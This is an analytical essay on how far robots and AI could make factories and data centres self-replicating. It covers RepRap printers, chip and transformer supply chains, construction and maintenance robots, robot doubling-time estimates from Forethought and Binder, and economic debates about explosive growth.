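Nobody built the lunar factory, but people have built thousands of RepRaps, 3D printers that make many of their own parts by laying down melted plastic in thin layers. Adrian Bowyer conceived the RepRap at the University of Bath. In May 2008 the first copy printed one of its own parts, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) report in *RepRap* that the copy worked just as well as its parent.

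The printer made 48 per cent of its own parts by number, not counting nuts, bolts and washers, and 13 per cent when those were included. People bought the remaining parts, assembled the machine and adjusted it with measuring tools that the printer couldn't make.

Edward Sells, who designed much of the printer's mechanism, estimated in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (2009) that a change of design could raise the share to 67 per cent. Three new tool heads, for resin, flexible plastic and an electrically conductive metal alloy, could raise it to 94 per cent. Even then, the printer could not make its motors, its heating element, its cables and some of its electronics. The RepRap project expected future versions to print their own circuits, but not the chips. The hardest parts for RepRap to make were much the same as for the lunar factory.

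RepRap spread despite its low closure. Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps and closely related printers after two and a half years. Companies had made some of these with other equipment. The parts a RepRap couldn't make were cheap and available worldwide, and people were willing to assemble a printer because it could make other useful things for them. Bowyer compared this to the way bees help flowers reproduce in return for nectar.

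A few thousand printers use a tiny fraction of the world's motors and bolts. A system with low closure can therefore grow quickly while it is small compared with its suppliers. If it needs 1 per cent of the world's supply of some part, it can double six times before that supply becomes a limit. AI data centres have much less room to grow in this way, because they already buy a large share of the most advanced chips.

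### The parts of a data centre

The table breaks a data centre down into its main parts, with a rough judgement of how much of the work is automatic.

| Part | What it takes to make | Mostly automatic | Mostly human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and memory | Silicon wafers, chemicals, gases, lithography and packaging machines | Running the fab | Building and repairing the machines |
| Networking | Switch chips, lasers, glass fibre, copper cable | Making fibre and circuit boards | Laying and connecting cables |
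| Cooling | Pumps, pipes, chillers, heat exchangers | Making standard parts | Fitting pipes and finding leaks |
| Transformers | Electrical steel, copper, insulation, oil | Rolling steel and drawing wire | Winding coils, assembly and delivery |
| Generators | Heat-resistant alloys, blades, shafts, copper coils | Much of the machining | Final assembly and repair |
| Steel frame | Iron ore or scrap, furnaces, rolling mills | Running the mill | Putting up the frame |
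| Concrete | Cement, sand, gravel, kilns | Running the cement plant | Setting moulds and steel reinforcement |

Automation has gone furthest where a factory makes a continuous flow of one material or huge numbers of identical items. People still do most of the work when each job is different, which includes nearly everything on a building site. They also do most of the work of making the specialised machines that automatic factories use, because companies make too few of them to justify an automatic production line.

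How close a network is to making a whole data centre depends on whether one measures by weight or by value. Most of a data centre's weight is concrete and steel, but computing hardware makes up 68 per cent of the cost, according to Epoch AI's figures. A network that made everything except the computing hardware would probably have more than 90 per cent closure by weight, but only 32 per cent by value.

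### Tracing a chip and a transformer

Advanced chips are made in fabs that are almost fully automatic, but a fab depends on machines and materials from hundreds of other companies. The most important machine prints the finest patterns using extreme ultraviolet light. It produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a powerful laser tens of thousands of times a second. Mirrors direct the light onto a patterned mask and then onto the wafer, because glass lenses would absorb it. Air would absorb it too, so all this happens in a vacuum.

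ASML assembles these machines in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Zeiss needs machines that polish the mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre and instruments that can measure errors that small. Mask makers need equipment that draws patterns with beams of electrons. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, which wear out and need replacing. Many of these machines also contain advanced chips. A network could start with a stock of chips, but every new fab would still use some of the output of the old ones.

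Very few people work on each chip, but many skilled people work on the equipment used to make it. ASML makes dozens of its most advanced machines a year, and technicians assemble and adjust them. Even if a robot could do every job inside the fab, the network still couldn't build a second fab without also making this equipment.

A large power transformer is a much older and simpler product. It changes voltage so that power can travel long distances at high voltage and reach a data centre at a lower one. Its core is a stack of thin sheets of special steel, which mills roll and heat to line up the steel's crystals and reduce the energy the core wastes. Workers wind insulated copper into coils around the core, dry the assembly, seal it in a tank of oil and test it. Much of the winding and assembly is skilled manual work, because manufacturers build large transformers to order.

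CleanTechnica's *US Hydropower Faces Supply Chain Challenges With Large Power Transformers* (2026) summarises an American national laboratory's report on what goes into large power transformers. It puts the industry's reliance on imports at 80 per cent, including the special steel and refined copper. Only a handful of factories in the world can make the highest-voltage models. Moving a finished transformer requires permits for an oversized load and special vehicles, of which the United States has few. Even the United States is therefore a long way from closure for transformers, which carry most of its electricity.

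The laboratory also found that companies supplying hydropower equipment struggle to hire people with more than ten years' experience. As production moved abroad, skilled workers retired or changed industries. This is a gap in information closure, because a network could have every drawing of a transformer and still lack the skill to wind its coils well.

A transformer factory mainly needs robots dexterous enough to handle large, varied objects, but to make chips the network would have to reproduce a long series of interdependent precision industries.

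### The arithmetic of the missing 5 per cent

Suppose a network makes 95 per cent of its output by value and has to import the other 5 per cent, for which there is no substitute. Each dollar of imports then supports $20 of output. If the rest of the world can supply $10 billion of the imported parts a year, the network can produce at most $200 billion a year, however many robots it has.

A network's output can be worth at most the value of its imports divided by the imports' share of that output. This limit is 10 times the value of the imports at 90 per cent closure and 100 times at 99 per cent. For a network that makes everything except computing hardware, it is only about 1.5 times.

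Reaching 95 per cent closure would let a network that once imported everything build 20 times as much each year from the same imports. After that one-time gain, its yearly output could grow only as fast as its imports. If imports grew by 10 per cent a year, so would output. If they stayed level, the network could add the same number of data centres every year but could no longer double its output.

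The network can escape this limit only if it keeps reducing the share it imports. To double its output every year on a constant supply of imports, it would have to halve that share every year, from 5 per cent to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on to about 0.005 per cent after ten years. Almost complete closure can therefore allow a large expansion, but it can't sustain exponential growth on its own.

The calculation assumes that prices stay the same. But if the network needed more of a scarce part than suppliers could make, the price would rise, and the part would make up more than 5 per cent of the value. Counting physical items is safer. If each data centre needs ten large transformers, and the network can neither make nor replace them, 1,000 transformers are enough for only 100 data centres, whatever they cost.

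### Ways around the missing parts

The weakest assumption is that nothing can replace the imports, because engineers can often substitute one material or machine for another. For example, they can wind some transformers with aluminium instead of copper, although the coils are bulkier. Older lithography machines can also make processors, but those processors do less work per watt, so a data centre needs more of them, along with more power and cooling. Substitution often replaces a scarce input with a larger quantity of other things, which is worthwhile for a network that can make those things itself.

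Engineers can also redesign a product so that it no longer needs the scarce part. The NASA team's own factory used only 18 elements, most of them common on the Moon. This cut the soil needed for full materials closure from 2,984 kilograms per kilogram of machinery to 45. RepRap users replaced the printer's rolling bearings with plain ones, which raised its share of self-made parts from 48 to 57 per cent.

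AI could make redesign much easier by searching for alternatives to thousands of parts at once. But Freitas and Gilbreath point out that adding a machine to fill one gap can create others, because the network may be unable to make that machine's parts. The examples also involve raw materials and simple mechanical parts. Neither project found a way to do without electronics, and a data centre needs chips.

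People could fill many of the remaining gaps. Forethought expects an early stage in which AI directs human workers, following their work through cameras and microphones and advising them as they go. It estimates this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over.

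The estimate for firms is probably too high, because the best firms often have better equipment and easier products as well as better management, and advice alone can't give the others those advantages. Even a full tenfold gain would happen only once. But AI could be especially useful where experienced workers are scarce. If it could teach a new worker to wind transformer coils in months instead of years, transformer makers could expand before robots could do the job.

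This would also change what closure requires. A network that still employs people isn't fully self-replicating, but it could grow quickly for as long as it could find and train enough workers. Altman's plan also relies on human labour at the start.

Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment could hold back all the rest if it improves slowly and has no good alternative. Lithography machines are the most likely to do this, because very few companies can make them or their main components, and the alternatives produce chips that use more power. Transformers are less likely to be a lasting obstacle, because many countries have made them for decades, and more trained workers and electrical steel would do much to increase the supply.

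## Robots that build and maintain data centres

In late 2026, robots move server racks, drive steel posts for solar farms and do rough digging, but people still do nearly all the skilled work of building and repairing data centres. Companies often announce robots long before they rely on them, so the table separates regular use from trials and plans.

| Work | Where | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
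| Moving server racks, tracking inventory | Several Meta data centres | Regular use |
| Swapping cables, restarting servers, reseating parts | Meta sites in Iowa and Ohio | Trials under human supervision |
| Driving piles for solar panels | Solar farms in the United States | Commercial use alongside human crews |
| Rough digging | Building sites in Texas and Nevada | First commercial use with an empty cab |
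| Sorting car parts | Two Mercedes-Benz factories | Proof of concept |
| Other solar and earth-moving work | MasTec's solar sites, Caterpillar's machines | Announcements |

### Maintenance at Meta

Meta already uses a self-driving tug to move heavy server racks and a wheeled robot to track inventory, according to tbreak. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that the company has also installed a mechanical finger that presses the power button on small computers such as Mac minis. None of these jobs requires a robot to take anything apart.

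Robots are still being tested on the harder jobs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes two-armed robots from Watney Robotics that have practised cabling at Meta's site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They work under supervision and are slower than human technicians. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that turns servers off and on again, and machines from ABB that reseat components by taking them out and pushing them firmly back in.

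Even the simpler robots have limits. The inventory robot can struggle with corners and cables. Meta is also testing it for inspections, but the robot's greyscale camera can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Staff complain about the time robots spend charging, and they have to move some robots between buildings by hand. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are the kind of equipment an AI data centre most needs to keep running.

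One anonymous Meta worker guessed that a successful cable-swapping robot system could eventually remove up to 80 per cent of the workload in some data-centre roles. Several news reports repeated the figure but made the claim broader. *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) applies it to the facilities' whole workload, and TechRadar's summary changes it to 80 per cent of technicians. The worker knows the job, so the guess is some evidence of how much time cabling takes, but it is not a measurement of what any robot has done.

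Maintenance robots would add little computing power by themselves. If 2 per cent of a site's chips were idle at any moment waiting for a technician, instant repairs would add about 2 per cent to its output. The larger benefit would come if robots let Meta open new sites faster than it could train people to maintain them. Its spokesperson says the company needs "more workers, not fewer", and it has started programmes to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year.

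### Driving piles and digging

Robots have made more progress outdoors, where some jobs involve repeating the same heavy action thousands of times. Built Robotics makes machines that drive the steel piles supporting solar panels into the ground. Its RPD 35 is an ordinary excavator with extra equipment, including baskets that hold nearly 200 piles. The machine uses survey data to find each position, drives in the pile and checks the result.

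Ten of Built's 72-ton machines are installing nearly 1,000 piles a day at a solar farm for Hyperion, Meta's largest data-centre project (Ticong, 2026, *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*). That is about 100 per machine. When Built launched the RPD 35, it estimated that one machine with a crew of two could install 300 a day, compared with 100 for a conventional team (pv magazine, 2023).

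The Hyperion machines therefore average about a third of the advertised rate. The gap may not reflect poor performance, since hard ground slows any pile driver and some of the ten may be drilling holes for the others. But it is a good reason to prefer results from working sites to launch estimates. In an interview with theCUBE, Built's chief executive cited a customer's study that found twice as many piles per hour of labour. That improvement is valuable, but this task still needs half as much labour as before, and people still do much of the other work on a solar farm.

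Built's customers are now ordering robots in larger numbers. The contractor Blattner signed a three-year agreement to use dozens of Built's robots across the United States, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025) lists surveying, drilling and trenching among their jobs. The robots will assist Blattner's crews rather than replace them. ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects* reports that the robots can work 24 hours a day, which helps at remote sites where contractors struggle to find workers.

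Digging is less repetitive, because the ground changes with every scoop. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics, a start-up led by former engineers from the driverless-car company Waymo, began running excavators with nobody in the cab. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that they are working in Texas and Nevada after a year of supervised tests. A site manager sets the plan, and the machine digs by itself and signals for help if it gets stuck. So far the machines mostly do early, rough work, such as clearing earth and preparing the ground for foundations.

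Bedrock's autonomous excavators moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth on a supervised job, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*. People drove the trucks that the excavators loaded. A later Bedrock project involves 1.2 million cubic yards, but The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* notes that this is the size of the project, not the amount the robots have moved. Bedrock says its machines are nearly as productive as human operators, but the sites have not been running long enough to show whether they are as dependable.

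Investors expect much more. In October Bedrock raised $600 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion (Thibault, *Bedrock Robotics digs up $600M in new funding*, 2026). Caterpillar has agreed to develop autonomous machines with the start-up FieldAI (Thibault, *Caterpillar partners with FieldAI for equipment automation*, 2026), and the contractor MasTec plans to use robots from Gritt on its solar sites (Thibault, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*, 2026). Neither announcement is evidence of what the machines can do.

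### Humanoid robots in factories

Much of the work inside a data centre has to be done by hand. The best recent result on a real production line comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5, a robot-control model that Google DeepMind released in November 2026 (Parada, 2026). At Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, the model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them in the right containers. A second model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

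The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept up with the line. The trial covered only one task, with rigid parts, so it didn't test whether the robot could connect a cable or repair a leaking pipe.

Even a robot that succeeds at each step 96 per cent of the time will often fail at jobs with many steps. If one failure spoils the job, it will complete a 20-step job only 44 per cent of the time. If it caught and corrected nine out of ten of its failures, it would complete the same job 92 per cent of the time.

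Results on other tasks are uneven. DeepMind released its previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, in July. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, published by humanoid.guide, reports that an Apollo robot running the model with one type of hand succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. Repairs usually involve both removing and installing parts, and to install a part the robot must line it up and feel whether it has caught.

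### AI agents that train robots

AI might also speed up robotics research. Researchers at Nvidia built ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents run experiments on real robots. Clark describes how it works in *Import AI 463*. Each station has two robot arms, cameras and a computer. An agent writes or changes the program that controls the arms, which then attempt the task. The system scores the attempt and puts the objects back where they started. The agent then reads the records, looks for the cause of any failures, consults published research and tries again.

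The agents reached a 99 per cent success rate on tasks that included putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. Nvidia also had them work on inserting a graphics card into a computer, which is close to a real data-centre job. Teams of eight agents found good solutions sooner than smaller teams.

This is a small feedback loop of its own, since better coding agents produce better robots without waiting for human engineers. Its weak point is that some tasks are hard to score and reset automatically. A camera can check whether a zip tie has been cut, and the next attempt needs only a new tie. Checking a welded pipe takes longer, and the robot can't undo the weld. Adding robots also brought diminishing returns, because the arms stood idle while agents read records, wrote code or waited for the language model.

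Rare failures also take longer to find when the task is long. A method that works 99.9 per cent of the time fails about once in a thousand attempts. If each attempt takes a minute, one robot can make a thousand in less than a day. If each takes an hour, it needs about six weeks. A large fleet can share the work, but only once it has been built.

OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2021 because it could make faster progress in fields with more data. The team had trained a mechanical hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019. OpenAI has since started a new robotics programme, which Constantin reports it will direct towards building data centres. The plan shows where OpenAI thinks robots will be most valuable to it, but it is much weaker evidence that robots can do this work than a robot already working on a site would be.

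### Why building sites are harder than factories

In a factory, each part reaches the robot in nearly the same position and under the same lighting, and engineers can fence off the area and design the product so that a machine can assemble it. On a building site, the robot has to move to each task, across ground that may have been a trench the day before. Rain turns soil to mud, other crews leave materials in the way, and water trucks drive up while an excavator is digging. An electrician may also do dozens of different jobs in a week, few of them often enough to justify a special machine.

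Few settings are worse for an autonomous system than a construction site, according to a view quoted by Athow and Hale (2026) in *Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments*. This fits the record so far. For years the most successful construction robots have been small machines that repeat one task, although larger and more flexible ones are starting to catch on (Thibault, 2026, *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*).

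Builders can avoid part of the problem by moving work off the site. Charge Robotics, a start-up founded by MIT engineers, makes portable factories that assemble sections of a solar farm near where they will stand, and MIT News reports that a prototype has already built one farm. Data centres suit this approach well because they contain many identical rooms and racks. Manufacturers could deliver whole sections with the pipes and wires already in place, and could replace loose cables with connectors that slide together, which would be much easier for a robot. The remaining site work would then be more like factory work, even if robots improved slowly.

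The argument that AI will close the gap quickly rests on how fast results are improving. Bedrock went from supervised tests to operating with no one in the cab in about a year. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox 93 per cent of the time, while the earlier model never managed it, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The success rate for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table rose from 29 to 75 per cent. Apptronik's chief executive says the Mercedes-Benz task needed only a few weeks of extra training and that performance fell only slightly on the real production line, according to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). Once one robot has learned a skill, the company can copy it to every other robot of the same type, whereas each human apprentice has to learn it from the beginning.

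These gains could continue for as long as AI keeps improving if robots mainly lack intelligence, but a cleverer model will help less if they mainly lack touch, durable hands and experience of rare mistakes. There is evidence for both. Better models have clearly made the same kinds of robot more capable, which supports the first possibility. But the gap between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in, and Meta's long trial of cabling robots, suggest that fine handwork will take longer to automate than driving piles. A few weeks of training per task is also quick for a factory with ten tasks but slow for a building site with a thousand, unless robots learn to apply skills from one task to another.

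### The most that automating site labour could save

Site labour is a small part of a data centre's cost. Epoch AI puts that cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $14 billion, or 32 per cent, is for everything except computing hardware. Automating site labour could save only part of that $14 billion, which also covers generators, transformers, cooling equipment and materials.

The workforce at OpenAI's Abilene site gives a rough idea of how much robots could save by replacing construction workers. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, on a $32 billion project that was due to take two years. If 3,000 people worked for the full two years, at an assumed $150,000 per person per year including overheads, their labour would cost $0.9 billion, or about 3 per cent of the total. With twice as many workers at $200,000 each, it would cost $2.4 billion, or 7.5 per cent. On that higher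 estimate, replacing all the workers with robots that cost nothing would let a company build only about 8 per cent more data centres for the same money.

Saving time could be worth more than saving wages. Crews need about 150 days to fit out a building once the roof is on. If robots working day and night halved this, the site would open 75 days earlier, cutting about 10 per cent from a two-year project. A 1.2-gigawatt site uses up roughly $7 billion of computing hardware a year, so opening it 75 days earlier could be worth about $1.5 billion, which is more than the lower estimate of the entire wage bill.

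Instant construction would save the full two years, but only if the chips, equipment and electricity were ready. If a site has to wait four years for a grid connection and can't generate its own power, finishing the building sooner saves no time. Some building work also takes time no matter who does it. Concrete, for example, needs several weeks to reach its full design strength.

Robots would matter most if companies wanted to build far more than the available workers could. At Abilene's staffing rate, adding 100 gigawatts of data centres a year would occupy about 500,000 workers at any one time. That is about 6 per cent of America's roughly eight million construction workers, and the shortage would be much worse among electricians and pipefitters. Adding 1,000 gigawatts a year would take five million workers. At that scale robots would be necessary even if they saved little on each building,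 and manufacturers would have to produce millions of them.

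## How fast machines could double their own number

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought tentatively estimates that robots able to do all physical work, directed by abundant AI, could at first double their number in about a year. The possible speed of the production loop depends heavily on this estimate, which comes from what Forethought calls a rough research note.

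### Three stages

Forethought divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Forethought expects to bring a one-time gain of about tenfold. In the second, robots do all the work of making more robots, including building the factories and machines this requires, and repeated doubling begins. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build larger things. Small objects are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface area relative to their mass and can take in material faster. Nobody has such machines, and the one-year estimate doesn't depend on them.

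Forethought expects robots to multiply more slowly than AI models. A lab can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but even with a perfect design, a company would need years to make millions of humanoid robots.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

One estimate, from Forethought, compares what factories produce with what they cost. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year takes a year to produce the equivalent of itself. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce the equivalent of that capital. Forethought printed both figures in billions, but they must be trillions. Using the same source, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving puts the country's private stock of equipment and structures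 at about $27 trillion in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

Forethought then makes several corrections. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Forethought considers this a small problem because determined companies have built very large ones in under a year. The calculation also leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Robots would probably cost less than people, and Forethought thinks the benefit of running factories day and night would outweigh the remaining cost. Finally, AI could run factories better than people do, which Forethought guesses would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

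The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, might be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

This is too fast, because today's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made the robot. Suppose owners normally spread a factory's cost over ten years. If robots have to double in one year, new factories must earn back their cost in that year, which makes the factory's share of each robot's cost ten times as large. Over two years, that share is only five times as large, and the robot does $480,000 of work, 4.8 times its original price. A two-year doubling is therefore affordable unless the factory accounts for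 nearly all of the original price, while a one-year doubling is affordable only if it accounts for less than about 16 per cent.

Building faster also costs more. To double the number of robots in five months, companies would have to build factories in weeks, which may not be possible. Allowing for both problems, Forethought lengthens its estimate to between one and two years. It then shortens the estimate because robot makers now pay people for design and management that AI could do cheaply. If that work is half the cost, handing it to AI halves the doubling time, to about a year or less.

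| | Factory estimate | Robot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 2 years | 5 months |
| After allowing for new factories | About 2 years | 1 to 2 years |
| After allowing for help from AI | 1 year or less | About 1 year or less |

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both get down to a year through a guess about how much AI would help. Forethought gives less weight to the robot estimate, and in one place concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong, which makes two years more plausible than one.

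### The delay before new plant starts work

Both estimates assume that the stock of machines doubles in the time a machine takes to pay for itself. If new machines started work immediately and helped to make the next ones, the stock would double in about 70 per cent of that time. If they took years to start work, doubling would take longer.

Suppose capital produces new capital equal to its own value every year and never wears out, but new plant takes L years to start work. The capital that existed L years ago produced the plant that starts work today. If capital grows at a continuous rate g, that earlier stock was e^(−gL) times today's, where e is about 2.718. The growth rate therefore solves g = e^(−gL), and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ g. Binder uses a model of this kind in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

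| Lag (L) | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time | Doubling time if capital is ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.7 years | 0.07 years |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |

Capital that is ten times as productive doubles ten times as fast if new plant starts producing immediately, but only about 2.6 times as fast if new plant takes two years to start. As machines become more productive, the pace of doubling depends more on this delay.

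The lag is usually shorter than the full construction time because builders commit materials gradually. Binder estimates that materials wait, on average, for about half the construction time. A fab that takes 4 to 5 years to build would then have a lag of 2 to 2.5 years. In the illustration, this gives a doubling time of 1.6 to 1.8 years.

### Counting the whole economy

Factories also depend on mines, power stations and builders, which Forethought's first estimate covers only indirectly. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes them. Binder starts from government tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, then adds data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast that equipment wears out. He calculates the fastest the economy could grow if it reinvested everything and concentrated on the goods that growth requires. He assumes that robots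 and AI replace every worker but that technology otherwise stays the same.

The table gives the results for factories running around the clock, with each row adding to the one above.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 1.0 years |
| Average lags of one month for equipment and six for structures | 1.2 years |
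| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

Binder's method is more thorough than Forethought's, and it gives a doubling time close to a year without assuming that AI manages factories better. But it uses short lags before new structures and equipment start work. If structures took an average of two years to start work and equipment three months, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 0.9 years to about 1.5.

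The figures also apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that, starting from today's mix, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Data centres make up only about 0.5 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. A network built to produce compute would spend far more on chips, and new chip factories are among the slowest to build. One reader objected that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that a larger industry could make up for long delays, but he had not studied the question in detail. His reply is more convincing for an economy that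 mostly produces steel and robots than for one that mostly produces compute.

Binder estimates that different production methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so it gains almost nothing from building a machine to last that long. It would do better with cheap equipment that wears out sooner. Cheap robot labour would also make some old methods attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill that used more workers and fewer machines.

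### Experience curves

Later doublings could be faster because producers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. An experience curve shows how far the cost per unit falls each time cumulative output doubles. Forethought reasons that if robots become half as expensive to make, the existing robots can make new ones twice as fast.

Forethought has no trustworthy data for robots, so it looks at other industries. Hardware industries needed between 1 and 2.5 doublings of output to halve their costs, and energy industries needed between 2 and 10. The figure for the whole economy is about 3. Computer chips needed only 0.2, but Forethought treats them as an outlier. It estimates that robots would need between 1 and 5 doublings.

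The next table illustrates the effect, assuming that the first doubling takes a year. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | First three doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 5 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 12, 9.5, 7.6 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 12, 6, 3 | 2 years |

Any steady fall in cost puts the loop above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If three doublings halve the cost, the total elasticity is about 1.33.

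The table leaves out the time lag, however. Cheaper robots let the same capital produce more, but they don't make concrete set sooner. Unless construction also gets faster, doubling times will fall much less than the table shows.

It is also hard to know what causes the curves. Output and research both grow over time, so either could be lowering costs. The figure of 3 for the whole economy counts doublings of cumulative research spending, not of goods produced. Forethought assumes that robot research would double whenever the number of robots did. This is plausible if AI does the research, but building more robots would not by itself double research.

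Forethought also extends the curves as far as the energy supply allows. It calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as companies had ever made and more than 10,000 for each living person. By then the doubling time would have fallen to a few days on its cautious assumption, a few hours on its middle one and less than a second on its most aggressive. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so at least the steepest curve would have to flatten long before then.

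### Flies, rats and solar panels

The rate at which living things multiply is another guide to the maximum speed. Bacteria can double their number in hours, but Forethought thinks they may be too simple to build up a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions their numbers can double in days. Rats are stronger and more intelligent, and their numbers can double in weeks. Forethought concludes that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks too.

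Flies and rats show that something with a brain and a moving body can reproduce that quickly. They are much weaker evidence about industry, because they eat food that other organisms have made. A colony of flies with only rock, water and sunlight would die. In terms of closure, animals import their materials almost ready to use, and their numbers keep doubling only while the food lasts. Unlike a rat, which makes only more rats, an industrial network has to copy its smelters, power stations and fabs.

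Algae are a fairer comparison, because they live on sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals. The fastest double every couple of hours. But Binder points out in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that algae can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or move energy over long distances, so they couldn't power an economy.

Binder instead calculates how quickly energy equipment could produce the energy needed to make more of the same equipment. Large installations of today's silicon solar panels need about a year, so an economy that ran on them could not double in weeks. A minimal design, with panels that last only a year and a type of solar cell not yet in large-scale production, could let the energy supply double in ten days to a month. Binder adds that robots and chips need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, which may limit growth more than energy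 does. So far, the case for doubling in weeks is much stronger for power supply than for computers.

### The economics of explosive growth

Standard economic models predict that growth would accelerate if machines could replace people throughout the economy. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains why. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can produce about twice as much with the same technology. It also does more research, which improves the technology, so output more than doubles. Today this process is slow because nobody can manufacture workers. If companies could, each round of growth would pay for a larger workforce in the next.

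Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weighed this argument against nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that if AI automates nearly all work, explosive growth (roughly ten times as fast as today's) is about as likely as not by the end of the century.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts rely on models in which output rises in proportion to capital. Normally, each extra machine adds less than the last. One important reason is that there are too few people to operate the machines. If robots could operate them, the models' assumption would be much more reasonable, so the dispute depends on whether any essential work would still need people.

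The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that such tasks, which they call weak links, would hold back everything else. In their model every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a third of the economy, total output would rise by less than 20 per cent, because the other two-thirds would not have changed. The result depends strongly on the elasticity, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

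Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), also says that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. This is a good reason not to infer economic growth from computing power alone. It is weaker evidence about robots that can do every job, because computers took over only some tasks and left the rest to people.

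Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, economic growth rises only to about 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The historical data behind the simulations are unreliable. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks were automated in the past. When they halved the estimated rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

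Binder replies that a few human tasks would limit growth less than this suggests. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. Jones and Tonetti's calculation for a third of the economy excludes this possibility because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. But Binder's reply works only if the workers can learn the job. A former accountant might soon learn to lay cable, but learning to assemble a lithography machine would take much longer. Even if workers could retrain, output that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in little more than four years, and growth would then slow sharply unless machines could do the last task too.

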